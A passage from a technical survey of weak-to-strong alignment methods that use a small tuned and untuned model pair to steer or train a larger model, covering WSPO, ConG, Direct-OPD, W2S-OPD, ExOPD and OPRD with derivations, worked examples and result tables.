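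The value model has a large effect even when it steers every token. Qwen3-1.7B's score from a separate reward model rose from −6.5 to 16.3 on harmful requests and from 1.8 to 5.5 on ordinary instructions. In these tests, the value model was as large as the model it steered. Hu and colleagues also report strong results using a 4B value model to steer Qwen3-8B and 14B, and a 3B one to steer Llama-3.1-8B, often with an even smaller share of tokens steered. The reward models used for training and judging belong to the same series, so they may share biases, although a check with GPT-4o showed similar trends.

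With steering, the untuned Llama-3 models matched their instruction-tuned versions on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty. Hu and colleagues attribute these shortfalls to the untuned models' poor fluency.

Uncertainty also fails to identify some of the tokens where a model needs help. Hu and colleagues note that some tokens with low entropy can strongly affect what follows. If an untuned model starts to comply with a harmful request in words to which it assigns high probability, a trigger based on uncertainty will not fire. Fei and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 missed up to a fifth of the alignment-related positions, and the lower thresholds in their experiments would miss more.

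## Preference training on the small pair's reward

All the methods so far run a guide model whenever the large model answers. Training the large model on the guide's signal instead lets it answer without the guide afterwards. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (WSPO), by Zhu and colleagues, does this with a fixed dataset of responses, using the small pair's log-ratio as a numerical target for each one. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), the small pair generates the responses and the large model learns to imitate them.

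### Turning the tilted distribution into a loss

WSPO aims at the tilted distribution. Dividing that distribution by $\pi_L$ and taking logarithms gives, for every response,

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{tilt}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_L(y\mid x)}=w\,\log\frac{\pi_+(y\mid x)}{\pi_-(y\mid x)}-\log Z'(x).$$

$Z'(x)$ is the rescaling factor, also called the partition function. Zhu and colleagues argue that it is close to 1, which makes its logarithm close to zero, and they leave it out. Their setting $\gamma$ is $1/w$. Multiplying through by $\gamma$ and replacing $\pi_{\mathrm{tilt}}$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, gives two quantities that should be equal, and the loss is their squared difference:

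$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WSPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\left(\gamma\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_L(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_+(y\mid x)}{\pi_-(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

Training starts with $\pi_\theta$ as a copy of $\pi_L$, so the first term is zero. The gradient then raises the probability of each response in proportion to the small pair's log-ratio, or lowers it if the log-ratio is negative. This is a bit like SFT with a separate weight for each example, where some weights are negative. The value of $\gamma$ determines how far each probability has to move before the loss is minimized.

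DPO needs pairs of responses because its labels only record which of two is better. The small pair of models scores each response on its own, so WSPO needs only one unlabeled response per prompt. In principle, a response that people rejected is as usable as one they preferred, because the small pair can give it a low or negative target.

### What γ asks for

Suppose the small pair's log-ratio on some response is +4, meaning that tuning made the response about 55 times more likely. With $\gamma=1$, the loss trains the large model toward the same change. With $\gamma=0.5$, the target is +8, which would make the response about 3,000 times more likely, and with $\gamma=0.1$ it is +40. Over 200 tokens, +40 is only a 22% increase in the average token's probability, so it isn't an unreasonable target for a long response.

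For a short answer, the target can be impossible to reach. If the large model gives an answer a probability of 0.5, and tuning multiplied the small model's probability for that answer by 1.6, then $\gamma=0.1$ requires the large model to multiply 0.5 by $1.6^{10}$, giving a "probability" of about 55. The target omits the partition function, which would have prevented this.

An idealised case shows how large the omission can be. Assume that the large model starts out identical to the untuned small one, and that the log-ratio follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 over its responses. Then $\log Z'$ works out as $w(w-1)/2$, and the targets for the response at +4 are:

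| γ | w | Target in WSPO | Target with the partition function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +4 | +4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | +8 | +7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | +40 | −5 |

At $\gamma=1$ the approximation is exact here, and at $\gamma=0.5$ it's tolerable. At $\gamma=0.1$ it predicts the wrong sign, because the tilted distribution at $w=10$ concentrates on responses with log-ratios around 9.5, so a response at +4 should become less likely, not more. Real log-ratios probably don't follow a normal curve that far out, so the numbers shouldn't be taken literally, but the approximation clearly gets worse as $\gamma$ falls.

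Estimating $Z'$ by sampling wouldn't solve the problem. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that with normally distributed rewards and a penalty of $\beta=0.1$, a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples. Rare responses with very high rewards dominate the average, and a sample of ordinary size contains none of them.

### Does the missing constant matter?

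WSPO's loss uses one response at a time, so the partition function can't cancel as it does in DPO, which leaves an unknown constant for each prompt. In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) analysed almost the same squared-error loss, with an ordinary reward in place of the small pair's. Their version adds a second network, $V(x)$, that learns this constant. They prove that training both networks together leads to the exact optimum, provided the data can contain every response the starting model could produce.

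They also explain when $V(x)$ can be left out. If the model trains on text it has just written, adding a constant to every response's reward doesn't change the average gradient, because the equal pushes on all the responses cancel out. WSPO trains on text from another source, where they don't cancel, so leaving out the constant would bias the training.

A simple remedy is to use two responses per prompt. The large model could then learn the difference between their log-ratios, and $Z'$ would drop out. REBEL, one of the methods that Matrenok and colleagues use for comparison, does this with ordinary rewards. The small pair can score both responses, so this would still need no human labels.

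Matrenok and colleagues' own method, QRPO, trains on single responses. It replaces each reward with its rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, among responses that the starting model wrote to the same prompt. The ranks are evenly spread by construction, so the partition function is exactly $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$. At $\beta=0.1$, the best response should become about ten times more likely and a middling one about 15 times less likely. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on two datasets, and QRPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 equalled or exceeded DPO's in all four combinations. Single responses can therefore work as well as pairs if the partition function is accounted for correctly. However, QRPO used an ordinary reward model, and it is an open question whether the same approach would improve WSPO.

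### The claim of amplification

Zhu and colleagues tested WSPO on a summarisation task with a reward for length, using Qwen2-1.5B to guide Qwen2-7B. They also tested it on general instructions and on the Anthropic Helpful-Harmless dialogues, where they compared it with DPO. They conclude that the small model's behaviour carries over to the large model and can even be amplified, though they cannot yet explain the amplification.

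At least part of the amplification needs no special explanation, because any $\gamma$ below 1 sets a target larger than the small model's shift. At $\gamma=0.1$, the target is ten times that shift. If the large model ends up at +6 on a response where the small pair is at +4, it has amplified the small model's shift but is still far short of the +40 target. A shift of more than $1/\gamma$ times the small model's would be surprising, which at $\gamma=1$ means any shift larger than the small model's.

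The same arithmetic affects comparisons with DPO. If the small model was tuned with a penalty of $\beta$, WSPO corresponds to tuning the large model with a penalty of $\gamma\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, that penalty is 0.01, so WSPO should be compared with DPO at 0.01. Like WSPO, DPO at that penalty can move the large model much further from its starting point than DPO at 0.1 can. Zhu and colleagues also run DPO at matched penalties.

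The main result is for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, whose win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts taken from Chatbot Arena, rose from 39.70% to 49.60%. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 reached 47.04%. GPT-4o mini was the judge, so these figures aren't comparable with scores judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

A ten-point gain on Arena-Hard is large, but outscoring the small model does not by itself show amplification. The large model starts out more capable, and the same change of style may raise its score more because its answers are more often correct. The length task is a cleaner test of transfer because measuring length doesn't require a judge model. A preferred length is also arbitrary, like the answer marker that Liu and colleagues' small model passed on, so a large model that adopts it must have got it from the small pair.

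### Letting the small pair write the training text

The other method, ConG, trains the large model on text from the small pair. To pass on fewer of the small model's mistakes than Burns and colleagues' weak labels did, it uses both small models to generate each response, a technique known as contrastive decoding. The next token's probability is

$$p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\frac{\pi_+(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_-(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{\,1-\alpha}}.$$

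At $\alpha=1$ this is the tuned small model alone, and at $\alpha=0$ it is the pure ratio. The large model plays no part in it. As in DExperts, the program considers only plausible tokens, here those that the tuned model rates at least a tenth as probable as its favourite. The full procedure has four steps:

1. The small model writes five responses to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A reward model scores them, and the small model trains with DPO on the best and worst of the five.
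2. The small pair writes one response to each prompt by contrastive decoding, always taking the top-scoring token.
3. The large model trains on these responses with ordinary SFT. This stage alone is called ConG-S.
4. The large model writes its own response to each prompt. It then trains with DPO, with the small pair's response as the preferred one and its own as the rejected one.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* claims to prove that lowering $\alpha$ raises the expected log-ratio of the text, but the proof mistakenly replaces $\pi_+^{\alpha}$ with $\pi_+$, and the claim is false in general. Suppose tuning moves two tokens from 80% and 20% to 85% and 15%. At $\alpha=0.5$ the decoder gives them 74% and 26%, which raises the probability of the token that tuning made less likely, and the expected log-ratio falls from 0.008 to −0.030. This happens because dividing by the untuned model's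 probability raises the probability of tokens that were rare before tuning, as well as tokens that tuning made more likely. In practice the log-ratio did rise steadily as $\alpha$ fell. The separate reward model's score stayed fairly high for $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5 and dropped sharply above 0.5.

The final step also assumes that the small pair's response is always better. It labels the large model's response as worse even when that response is correct and the small pair's is not. The justification is that the small pair's text should have the higher log-ratio, but a higher log-ratio doesn't guarantee a better answer.

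### ConG's results

The main tests used 3-billion-parameter pairs to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and raw win rates on Arena-Hard. WeakTeacher trains on preference labels from a small model, and AuxConf uses Burns and colleagues' confidence loss.

| | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard |
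|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model after DPO | 29.4% | 44.3% | 31.4% | 29.3% |
| Large model before training | 32.3% | 40.1% | 28.1% | 25.2% |
| SFT on untuned small model's text | 17.8% | 31.3% | 13.7% | 13.8% |
| SFT on tuned small model's text | 33.0% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 25.9% |
| AuxConf | 21.2% | 32.1% | 16.7% | 13.5% |
| WeakTeacher | 36.8% | 52.0% | 30.8% | 34.0% |
| WSPO, on small model's text | 18.6% | 33.7% | 17.3% | 16.9% |
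| ConG-S | 38.7% | 57.8% | 33.7% | 39.2% |
| ConG | 43.0% | 61.2% | 38.3% | 43.3% |

Ordinary text from the tuned small model hardly changed the large model, but text from contrastive decoding raised Qwen's Arena-Hard score by almost 18 points before any DPO, so the second small model made a big difference. GPT-5 as judge gave lower scores, and human raters, who scored a tenth of the material, gave higher ones, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

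Only one of the four columns, Qwen on AlpacaEval, is strictly weak-to-strong, because there the tuned small model scores lower than the large model did before training. In the other three (Qwen on Arena-Hard and Llama on both benchmarks), the tuned small model scores higher. Still, the large models do more than catch up, since they finish well above the small models that guided them.

Much of the gain comes from the training responses themselves. The 3B Qwen model reached 33.3% on AlpacaEval and 51.8% on Arena-Hard after training on its own contrastive responses. The 7B model, trained on the same responses, scored only five or six points higher.

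The supervision is also less weak than the name suggests, because the reward model that ranked the small model's responses has 8 billion parameters, as many as the models ConG is meant to improve. Anyone with that reward model could use it to tune the large model directly. The experiments don't compare ConG with direct tuning, on the grounds that all supervision of the large model should come from the small one. They show that ConG beats other ways of learning from a small model, but not that it is a good substitute for tuning the large one directly.

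WSPO's poor scores here are weak evidence about the method as Zhu and colleagues designed it. For this comparison, the researchers replaced its dataset with responses that the small model had written, and they acknowledge that the change hurts it. The loss is probably the reason. On text that the tuned small model writes, the log-ratio is positive on average, because a KL divergence is never negative. The targets are then mostly positive, and at $\gamma=0.1$, apparently the setting used, they are ten times the log-ratio. The large model is therefore trained to make nearly everything the small one wrote far more likely, which amounts to copying it. WSPO's scores are close to those from SFT on the untuned small model's text, which fits this explanation.

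### The size gap

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reports that gains shrink as the size gap between the small pair and the large model grows. A 7B pair improved a 7B model much more than a 1.5B pair did. The paper's interpretation is that a pair closer in ability to the large model supervises it better. But a 7B pair also writes better text than a 1.5B pair, whatever model learns from it, so the comparison can't show whether the larger gain came from the smaller gap or the better text.

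Holding the guide fixed would separate the effect of its quality from the effect of the gap in ability between the guide and the model being trained, and the main results allow a rough check. With the 3B Qwen pair as guide, the average over both benchmarks' raw and adjusted win rates rose by about 22 points for the 3B model and 17 points for the 7B model. That agrees with the reported trend, although the 7B model had less room to improve. With the Llama pair as guide, the larger model gained more, with a rise of about 15 points for the 8B model and 13 for the 3B model. The two Llama models started only about five points apart, so the gap in ability was small despite the difference in size. The quality of the guide clearly matters, but the evidence for a separate effect of the gap is weak.

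Small pairs from another model family worked about as well as pairs from the same family. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51.7% when trained with the Llama pair, compared with 52.7% with the Qwen pair. Llama-3-8B averaged 42.8% with the Qwen pair and 41.6% with the Llama pair.

### Data, cost and borrowed text

ConG needs only prompts, since the small pair writes the responses. WSPO also needs a dataset of responses, and its results depend on where those responses come from. Neither method requires the small and large models to share a vocabulary, because ConG passes on plain text, and in WSPO each model can compute the probability of a whole response with its own tokens.

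In the ConG experiments, WSPO took about 17 GPU-hours to train the 7B model, ConG-S took 11, and both stages of ConG took 14. The ConG figures exclude the time spent generating responses with the small pair before training. These responses are generated only once, but contrastive decoding runs two models for every token and doesn't yet combine well with the usual ways of speeding up generation.

Both methods still train all of the large model, and someone has to collect preferences to tune the small one. A developer who has that preference data could instead run plain DPO on the large model for a similar cost. The methods make more sense when tuning the small model was expensive, as with RL, or when the two small checkpoints are public but the data behind them is not.

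Both methods are also limited because they train the large model on text it did not write. ConG's first stage teaches the model to imitate that text, which can do harm when the text is worse than the model's own. Matrenok and colleagues measured this effect using the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, which are weaker than what their models could already write. SFT on those responses cut an 8B Llama model's length-controlled win rate from 18.1% to 9.8%, and a 7B Mistral model's from 27.2% to 13.4%. SFT on responses from a stronger model raised the Llama model's win rate to 23.0% but still lowered the Mistral model's by two points.

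WSPO doesn't have to train the large model to imitate a bad response, because the small pair can give that response a negative target. However, preference methods such as DPO often lower the probability of both responses in a training pair, as Matrenok and colleagues point out, and the lost probability shifts towards text that the training data doesn't cover. If the small model was tuned this way, its log-ratio may be negative for the preferred response too. WSPO then trains the large model to make both responses less likely, without specifying what it should write instead. At $\gamma=0.1$, the target reduction in log-probability is ten times the small model's. Any improvement has to come from how the change generalises to other text.

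Whether a model learns better from its own responses or a stronger model's depends on how far training lets it move from its starting point. When Matrenok and colleagues used a fairly strong penalty, $\beta=0.1$, training on the starting model's responses worked better than training on a stronger model's. With a weaker penalty, $\beta=0.003$, the stronger model's responses gave the best results overall. A small pair's text is usually worse than a stronger model's, so the large model's own responses are more promising training data in the weak-to-strong case.

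## Training the large model on its own outputs with the small pair's signal

The large model can write its own training text while the small models only score it. These methods build on on-policy distillation, a common way of passing a skill from one model (the teacher) to another (the student). The student answers a prompt, the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In older forms of distillation, the student learns from text the teacher wrote, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

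With the small tuned model as teacher and the large model as student, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_+(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt together with the response so far. RL on checkable problems usually gives one reward for a whole answer, while this loss gives a signal at every token.

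The experiments with these methods use mathematics, code, logic puzzles and a few other tasks with checkable answers. They do not test whether a large model takes on human values. A small model that has learned to check its arithmetic may pass that habit on to a large one, but this would be weak evidence that it could also pass on honesty or harmlessness.

### Why imitation pulls a stronger model down

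The loss is smallest when the two models agree exactly, whichever was better before training. This explains why R1-Distill-7B fell from 56.7% to about 50% on AIME 2024 when Feng and colleagues trained it to imitate a weaker small model.

Suppose that at some point in a solution there are only two possible next steps, one right and one wrong:

| | Right step | Wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.8 | 0.2 |
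| Small model, untuned | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Small model, tuned | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Target when imitating the tuned small model | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Tilted target, $w=1$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |

After RL, the small model still chooses the right step less often than the large model does, so training the large model to imitate it makes the large model worse. But the small pair's log-ratio, which measures how RL changed the small model's probabilities, is higher for the right step. The large model therefore improves when it is trained on its own outputs with this log-ratio as the signal.

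### Direct On-Policy Distillation

Feng and colleagues turned this idea into a training method in July 2026, called Direct On-Policy Distillation, or Direct-OPD. In its standard form, each update has four steps:

1. The large model writes four responses to each of 64 mathematics problems and stops each one after at most 2,048 tokens.
2. At every position, the program lists the 16 tokens that the large model considers most likely.
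3. The two small models process the same text. The reward for each listed token $v$ is its log-ratio, $r_t(v)=\log\pi_+(v\mid s_t)-\log\pi_-(v\mid s_t)$.
4. The update raises the probability of tokens with above-average rewards and lowers the rest, while a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

The reward part of the update follows the gradient

$$\sum_t\sum_{v\in S_t}\bar p_t(v)\,r_t(v)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t),$$

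where $S_t$ is the list of 16 tokens and $\bar p_t$ is the large model's probabilities rescaled to sum to one over that list. Training treats $\bar p_t(v)\,r_t(v)$ as a fixed number and doesn't differentiate through it. A simpler version would use only the token that the large model actually wrote. Averaging over 16 candidates gives a less noisy estimate at almost no cost, because the small models compute probabilities for the whole vocabulary anyway.

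For example, suppose three tokens hold all the probability, at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their log-ratios are +0.1, +0.7 and −1.0. The average reward is 0.17. The gradient on each token's logit is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, which gives −0.042, +0.159 and −0.117. The first token's logit falls even though tuning made that token slightly more likely in the small model, because tuning favoured the second token much more.

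Restricting the reward to the large model's own likely tokens helps exclude unreliable ratios between tiny probabilities, because a token with almost no probability under both small models is usually unlikely under the large model too. Like adding logits, the method requires all three models to share a vocabulary.

With a KL penalty of weight $\alpha = 1/w$, the ideal result for whole responses is the tilted distribution at guidance strength $w$. However, Direct-OPD credits each token only with its own log-ratio, not with those of later tokens. If the penalty also acts token by token, the target at each position is the distribution produced by adding logits, so it has the same error on openings that the small and large models continue differently.

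Interpreting the log-ratio as a reward is also less exact here than in preference tuning. For some experiments, Feng and colleagues trained the small models themselves without a KL penalty, which the exact identity between log-ratio and reward requires. In these cases, the log-ratio records what RL changed but doesn't measure the reward behind the change.

### Results with a weaker teacher

The main small pair was R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, which is the same model after RL. RL had raised the model's score from 28.5% to 51.3% on AIME 2024 and from 24.0% to 37.5% on AIME 2025.

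Two of the three large models were already better than JustRL-1.5B, so these cases are strictly weak-to-strong. R1-Distill-7B rose from 56.7% to 63.1% on AIME 2024 and from 40.5% to 48.8% on AIME 2025. Qwen3-4B rose from 72.5% to 77.6% and from 65.6% to 68.8% on the same benchmarks. Imitating JustRL-1.5B could not have produced these gains, because it would have made both models worse.

The third model, Qwen3-1.7B, improved most on AIME 2024, from 48.3% to 58.3%, but it started below its teacher and is barely larger. On AIME 2025 it rose from 36.8% to 43.2%. It finished above the teacher on both tests.

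Each AIME has only 30 problems, so five points is one and a half problems. Feng and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem, which reduces sampling noise but doesn't broaden the test. As a rough indication of the remaining noise, two evaluations of R1-Distill-7B before training differed by 0.4 points on one test and one point on the other. All four results in the strict cases are gains, of between three and eight points.

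Feng and colleagues also tested a second small pair, Nemotron-1.5B and its RL-tuned version QuestA. QuestA scores 72.5% on AIME 2024, about 21 points above JustRL, so neither of the models it helped to train is a strict case. Although QuestA is a much stronger teacher, the gains were similar to those from the JustRL pair. Qwen3-1.7B gained 10.7 points, compared with 10.0 from the JustRL pair, and R1-Distill-7B gained 4.9, compared with 6.4. They also applied the two pairs one after the other to Qwen3-1.7B, and report that the second added to the gains from the first.

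They also checked whether the large models had come to resemble the small ones, by counting how many of the most likely tokens they shared. The overlap became high for R1-Distill-7B, whose reasoning style is close to the small pair's. It stayed lower in transfers between models with different reasoning styles, although the large models there improved too.

### What it costs compared with direct RL

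Feng and colleagues compared two ways of improving R1-Distill-7B. The first was to run RL on it directly. The second was to run RL on R1-Distill-1.5B for the same number of steps and then transfer the change with Direct-OPD.

On 32 A100 GPUs, 1,500 steps of RL took about 320 hours for the 7B model and 160 hours for the 1.5B model. The transfer took another four hours on eight GPUs. Direct RL on the 7B model therefore used about 10,200 GPU-hours, while RL on the small model followed by transfer used about 5,150, nearly all of them for the small model's RL. For a similar running time, the transfer method also gave higher accuracy on AIME 2025, provided that the small model had trained for at least 600 steps. At 300 steps, RL had not yet changed the small model in a useful enough way.

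The same approach worked with Qwen3 models that had their long reasoning mode switched off. After 100 steps of RL on the 1.7B model, the transfer brought the 4B model to 63.5% on AIME 2025, the same score the 4B model reached when trained with RL directly.

The transfer takes little compute because it needs little text. In each update the large model generates at most about half a million tokens, while an update in the small model's RL run could use up to 67 million. Feng and colleagues also compare their Qwen3-1.7B result with the Polaris project's week-long RL run on the same model. The transfer took 32 GPU-hours and Polaris took more than 5,000, but the first figure excludes the compute used to train JustRL. The comparison is therefore fair only for someone who downloads a public small pair instead of training one.

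### Where the reward becomes unreliable

In a test with Qwen3-1.7B, training on longer responses improved accuracy less, even though full solutions to AIME problems often run to many thousands of tokens. The model's average accuracy over the two AIME tests started at about 42.6%. After 40 updates, it rose to 48.8% with training responses of up to 2,000 tokens, but only to 45.6% with responses of up to 6,000 tokens, about half the gain.

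To see how far the effect of short training extends, Feng and colleagues took 64 long responses and computed the average log-ratio of the trained model's likely tokens at each position. Training on 2,000 tokens had shifted the model towards tokens that RL had made more likely in the small model across all 16,000 or so positions, so the change evidently generalises beyond the openings used in training. The model trained on 6,000 tokens had shifted further but was less accurate.

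Their tentative explanation is that the late parts of long responses differ from what the small models usually write. Both small models may give the next token a tiny probability there, which would make the log-ratio mostly noise. Another possibility is that the 6,000-token model moved too far in 40 updates, regardless of where the signal came from. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

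A weak KL penalty lets the large model drift into text where the log-ratio is high but meaningless. The best fixed value of $\alpha$ differed between combinations of models, and the average reward didn't predict it. In one combination a higher reward came with lower accuracy, and in another it came with the best accuracy. A developer therefore can't judge a run by whether the reward is still rising, and needs a separate test with known answers.

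Feng and colleagues also tried adjusting $\alpha$ automatically. Before each update, the program raises $\alpha$ by 1% if the average log-ratio is positive and lowers $\alpha$ by 1% if the average is negative. It keeps $\alpha$ between 0.5 ($w=2$) and 2.5 ($w=0.4$). This tends to bring the average log-ratio to zero, where the small model gives the large model's likely tokens, on average, about the same probability after tuning as before.

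Zero has no special importance in the theory. If the large model started out identical to the untuned small one, the ideal result at $w=1$ would be the tuned small model, whose average log-ratio is positive. The rule would tighten the penalty before training reached that result, so it is better seen as a cautious rule of thumb that keeps the model from over-optimizing the reward.

### Distilling a combined teacher

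Yu and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and two universities, published Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation (W2S-OPD) in the same month. They build a teacher by adding the small pair's logit difference to the logits of a frozen copy of the large model, then train the large model to match this teacher with ordinary on-policy distillation. The teacher is the same system that other researchers use for steering at decoding time.

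Although the description sounds different, the aim is almost the same as in Direct-OPD. Call the combined teacher $\pi_{\mathrm{comb}}$. Writing out its probabilities gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{comb}})=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_L)-w\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi_\theta}[r_t(v)]+\log Z(s_t)$$

at each position. The last term doesn't depend on the model in training, so minimising the left side means maximising the log-ratio reward with a KL penalty. The two methods differ in how they estimate this objective. Direct-OPD uses the large model's 16 most likely tokens and an adjustable penalty, while W2S-OPD uses the combined teacher's top 32 tokens and a fixed $w$, set to 1 for mathematics and 0.75 for code.

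Yu and colleagues also use pairs that have nothing to do with tuning. They tried three kinds of contrast, each with Qwen3-8B as the large model. The scores are averages over four mathematics competitions and three programming benchmarks:

| Contrast | Stronger side, mathematics | Large model, mathematics | Stronger side, code | Large model, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model after and before RL | 48.8% | 17.0% → 51.8% | 61.5% | 57.6% → 60.9% |
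| 4B model and 0.6B model, no extra training | 14.9% | 17.0% → 23.0% | 54.8% | 57.6% → 58.8% |
| 4B model with a correct and a wrong hint | 14.9%* | 17.0% → 18.4% | 54.8%* | 57.6% → 58.7% |

*Score without any hint.

The first row is the main result, but the expert there is weaker only in the sense that it is smaller. Its mathematics score is nearly three times the large model's starting score. Simply imitating the expert raised the large model to 46.5%, which accounted for about 85% of the total gain. Using both small models added the remaining 5.3 points and put the large model three points above the expert. On code, the large model stayed slightly below the expert.

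Yu and colleagues kept Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem at length before answering, switched off, so the starting score of 17.0% is not a good measure of what the model can do. After training on mathematics alone, the large model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 38.9% to 56.5%. Mathematics training is unlikely to have taught it that much science, so the small pair probably brought out a general habit of careful reasoning.

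The second row is the more interesting result for weak-to-strong training because both small models are weaker than the large one. The idea is that a 4B model differs from a 0.6B model in the same general direction as a better model differs from a worse one. Replacing the 0.6B model with a 1.7B one, which narrows the difference, reduced the gain from 6.0 to 4.7 points. The gain also varied by competition, with 11.1 points on one and only 1.4 on another. Yu and colleagues compare the result only with the untrained large model, so it isn't clear how much of the gain a simpler form of extra training might have produced.

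The hints in the third row come from a correct solution and a wrong one. This setting gives the smallest gain in mathematics, and it requires reference solutions, which a developer could also use to run RL on the large model.

To find out what each contrast favours, Yu and colleagues looked at the 1% of tokens with the highest log-ratios in 200 solutions. For the RL pair, 15.7% of these tokens came from passages where the model plans its approach, compared with 8.6% of all tokens. Another 24.0% came from passages that carry out a step, compared with 40.7% of all tokens. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when steering at decoding time. The small pair mostly affected the choice of approach, while the large model still did the calculation. With the hints, 16.4% of the top tokens came from final answers, probably because the hints contained answers.

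Running three frozen models instead of one teacher made each update only about 20% slower, because generating responses takes most of the time. A full run of 100 updates took roughly 58 GPU-hours on B200 GPUs, not counting the 500 RL steps that produced the mathematics expert.

### Guidance strengths above 1

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, explain what happens when $w$ exceeds 1. They start by showing that ordinary on-policy distillation is already a form of KL-penalised RL. For any reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$,

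$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_+)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_+(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Imitating the teacher means maximising a log-ratio reward minus a KL penalty, with equal weight on both. The reference model cancels when the weights are equal, so the choice of reference matters only when the reward is weighted differently.

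This also helps explain why imitation harms a stronger model. If the reference is the large model, the reward is $\log(\pi_+/\pi_L)$, which is negative wherever the small model assigns a good step a lower probability than the large model does. Direct-OPD changes the reward to $\log(\pi_+/\pi_-)$ but still penalizes divergence from $\pi_L$.

In the simplest case, the student is the same model as the untuned teacher. Putting a weight $w$ on the reward then leads to

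$$\log\pi_\theta=\log\pi_++(w-1)\,(\log\pi_+-\log\pi_-)+\text{constant}.$$

At $w=1$ the student copies the teacher. Between 0 and 1 it ends up between the untuned and tuned models, and above 1 it continues past the tuned model in the same direction. For instance, if tuning raised the probability of the right step from 0.4 to 0.6, then $w=2$ raises it to 0.77.

Yang and colleagues call this ExOPD, for reward extrapolation. They report that it consistently beats standard on-policy distillation, and that a student can outperform the experts it learned from. In one test, they used RL to train copies of a model into experts, each in a different subject, then combined their skills in the original model. ExOPD was the only method they tried that produced a combined model better than every expert.

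Their teachers are the same size as the student or larger, so these results don't show that extrapolation helps with a weaker teacher. For weaker teachers, the available evidence favors moderate values of $w$. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy rose with $w$ at first and then fell on most benchmarks, and the fixed penalties that Feng and colleagues used correspond to values of $w$ between 0.5 and 1.25. A large model also doesn't need $w$ above 1 to outperform a small teacher, because it starts from its own distribution. Extrapolation relies on further change in the same direction being an improvement, but a small model's RL run may have stopped at the point where further change would do harm.

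### On-Policy Reverse Distillation

Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD both maximise the small pair's log-ratio. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) object that the log-ratio only contains improvements that the small model found. Their method, OPRD, trains the large model by ordinary RL with a verifier, a program that checks each answer, and uses the small pair to speed up training.

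At each token, RL produces a gradient $g_t$, which is the direction in which the large model's logits should move to earn more reward. The program also computes the small pair's log-ratios at that position, subtracts their mean and scales the result to length 1. Call this direction $d_t$. The update becomes

$$\tilde g_t=g_t+\lambda_t\,(d_t\cdot g_t)\,d_t,$$

which enlarges the part of the gradient that lies along $d_t$ and leaves the rest alone. In most experiments $\lambda_t$ reaches 0.5. If the gradient is 0.6 along the small pair's direction and 0.8 at right angles to it, the new values are 0.9 and 0.8. If it is −0.6 along that direction, because the verifier rewarded something that tuning made less likely in the small model, the new value is −0.9. The small pair determines which line to stretch the gradient along, and the verifier determines which way to go.

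The method only rescales the gradient, so it adds no new target. Park and colleagues prove that the rescaled gradient is zero exactly when the original is. They note that the proof covers changes to the logits for a fixed response and doesn't extend to the model's weights, where gradients from different tokens can cancel.

OPRD amplifies agreement with the small pair from the start, but phases in the amplification of opposition over the first 30 to 75 updates. Amplifying opposition is risky at first, when the large model still solves few problems and a correct answer may contain many bad steps. The small pair's influence fades on its own as training continues, because the RL gradient becomes closer to perpendicular to $d_t$.

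The design makes OPRD unsuitable for passing on a preference that the verifier doesn't reward. It also fails when the verifier gives no useful signal. The gradient depends on differences in reward between several answers to the same question, so if all of them are wrong, OPRD has no gradient to amplify. In one test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave mostly invalid answers to logic puzzles. OPRD left it below 20% accuracy, while plain imitation of a larger teacher reached 40.5%.

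OPRD also lacks the main saving of the other two methods because it requires RL on the large model. Each update takes about 12% longer than in ordinary RL, but Park and colleagues report that OPRD reached the teacher's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than GRPO, a standard RL algorithm.

### A comparison of the methods

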